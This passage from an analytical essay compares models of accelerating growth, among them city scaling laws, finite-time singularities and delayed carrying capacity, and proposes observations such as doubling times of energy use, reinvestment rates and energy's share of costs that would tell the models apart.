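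The formula suggests that "eventually" is very far off. With β at 1.2, a typical value for wealth and invention, the interval between the major innovations needed to sustain growth halves only when the population grows 32-fold. The population would have to grow about 300 million-fold to shorten the interval from 50 years to one. If the same formula applied to the world economy, a 300-fold expansion would shorten a 50-year interval only to about 16 years. A society would run out of land for solar panels long before the interval fell to one year.

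The evidence for the cycles is thin. New York's population record shows successively shorter bursts of accelerating growth, which match the equation with β at 1.09. But most of the data compare different cities at one time rather than following one city over time. *Scaling trajectories of cities* used Swedish data to test whether such comparisons predict how a single city changes, and found that wages rise much more as a city grows than the comparisons imply. This supports increasing returns but casts doubt on the predicted growth path.

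A missed innovation also doesn't have to cause collapse. Physics World's *The one scale that rules them all*, a review of West's book, notes that cities rarely die, even after a catastrophe as severe as the bombing of Hiroshima.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the equation to a whole civilisation that the internet has joined into one virtual city. They expect the civilisation eventually to need innovations faster than it can produce them and reach "burnout", unless it notices in time and chooses stability over growth. They offer this conjecture to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, so there is no known case to test it on.

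They also say that the intervals add up to a finite time only if β is above 2, and that exchanges between AI systems might raise β that far. That threshold holds if each cycle adds the same number of people. If each cycle doubles the population, the intervals add up to a finite time for any β above 1. With β at 1.2 and a first interval of 50 years, all the later innovations would arrive within about 390 years. The deadline therefore depends on how much each innovation achieves, which neither paper's theory predicts.

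Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, put the moving ceiling into the logistic equation itself. Part of the ceiling comes from nature and part from what the population built earlier:

K(t) = A + B × N(t − τ)

The delay τ is the time that past work takes to affect the ceiling. In the version where births outpace deaths and people compete for resources, the outcome depends on b, a rescaled B. If b is between 0 and 1, each addition to the ceiling leads to a smaller one, and the population settles at the natural ceiling divided by (1 − b). That is twice the natural ceiling at b = 0.5 and ten times at b = 0.9. If b is 1 or more, growth continues forever in steps, each a plateau followed by a sudden rise. Other settings lead to oscillations, extinction or a finite-time singularity.

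In such a model, a plateau in energy use could last for decades without indicating the final level. Solar power fits this model fairly well, because grids, batteries and new industries take years to build, and each one raises the amount of solar power the economy can use. But b can't stay at 1 or more forever, because earlier work can't increase the supply of sunlight.

Johansen and Sornette, who dated the singularity to about 2052, start from a similar idea. They assume that technology raises the ceiling faster than population grows, which removes the limit from the logistic equation and leaves hyperbolic growth. Because innovation helps drive growth towards the singularity in their model, another invention of the usual kind can't postpone it, whereas in Bettencourt and West's account a large enough invention can.

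Friction and the finite size of the system stop the growth. Johansen and Sornette compare this to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until air drag and contact with the surface stop it. The comparison explains how an accelerating process can end abruptly, but not what would act as friction in an economy. They list a correspondingly broad range of futures: a severe decline, a shift towards knowledge instead of material wealth, or settlement of other planets followed by another acceleration.

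Acceleration can also fade without reaching a ceiling. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, model inventions as combinations of earlier ones and let old technologies go out of use. Whether a singularity appears depends partly on how quickly technologies age.

### Which observations would separate the models

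The most direct test is to time successive doublings of energy use or output. In the worked example with feedback, the first three doublings of energy use take 20, 14 and 10 years, compared with 23 or 24 years each without feedback. A doubling time that became short and then stayed constant would point to machines that build more machines without getting better at it. Two doublings would probably settle the question, but at the average growth rate since 1964 they would take about 65 years.

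Reinvestment should change sooner, because an economy has to build extra factories before it can use them. An automated economy using present-day solar panels could grow by at most 0.48 a year, so to grow at 0.30 it would have to reinvest more than 60 percent of its net output. Energy use provides a similar test. If panels have an energy payback time of one year, growth of 30 percent a year would take about 30 percent of all energy. Making the panels installed in 2025 took about 1 percent. If this share stayed near 1 percent, a solar-powered explosion could not be under way.

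Tracking energy's share of costs would show whether cheap energy was itself driving growth. The share shrinks as energy gets cheaper unless people keep finding enough new uses for it. This test needs many years of data, since a single oil shock can move the share by several percentage points. It also would not detect acceleration from AI research, which could happen while energy's share was shrinking.

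The share of tasks that people still do is a useful guide to whether growth is becoming explosive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, that share would have to fall more than ten times as fast as it has so far for growth to reach 30 percent a year. A change that large would be visible within a few years, even with crude measurements.

Once energy use starts to slow, the price of power can help explain why, just as it can for solar installations. Cheap power would suggest a lack of uses or machines, while expensive power would suggest an obstacle in supply.

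Several popular indicators don't distinguish between the models. A record year or a slump in solar installations is compatible with all of them, and so is a good fit to past data. LePoire suggests watching whether poorer countries catch up with the leaders in productivity, which would mean that technology was spreading faster than the leaders could invent it. But poorer countries could catch up by speeding up, without any slowdown among the leaders. Energy use per person, another of his indicators, can fall simply because electric cars replace petrol ones.

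Even a clear peak in the growth rate doesn't show what caused it. World population growth peaked around 1970, when there were about 3.7 billion people. In the growth equation with an exponent of 0.5, the peak comes at a third of the ceiling, which implies a ceiling of about 11 billion. That happens to match a projection LePoire cites, in which population peaks around 2100. With an exponent of 1, the implied ceiling is 7.4 billion, which the world has already passed. Neither number measures how many people the Earth can feed, because growth slowed when richer families chose to have fewer children.
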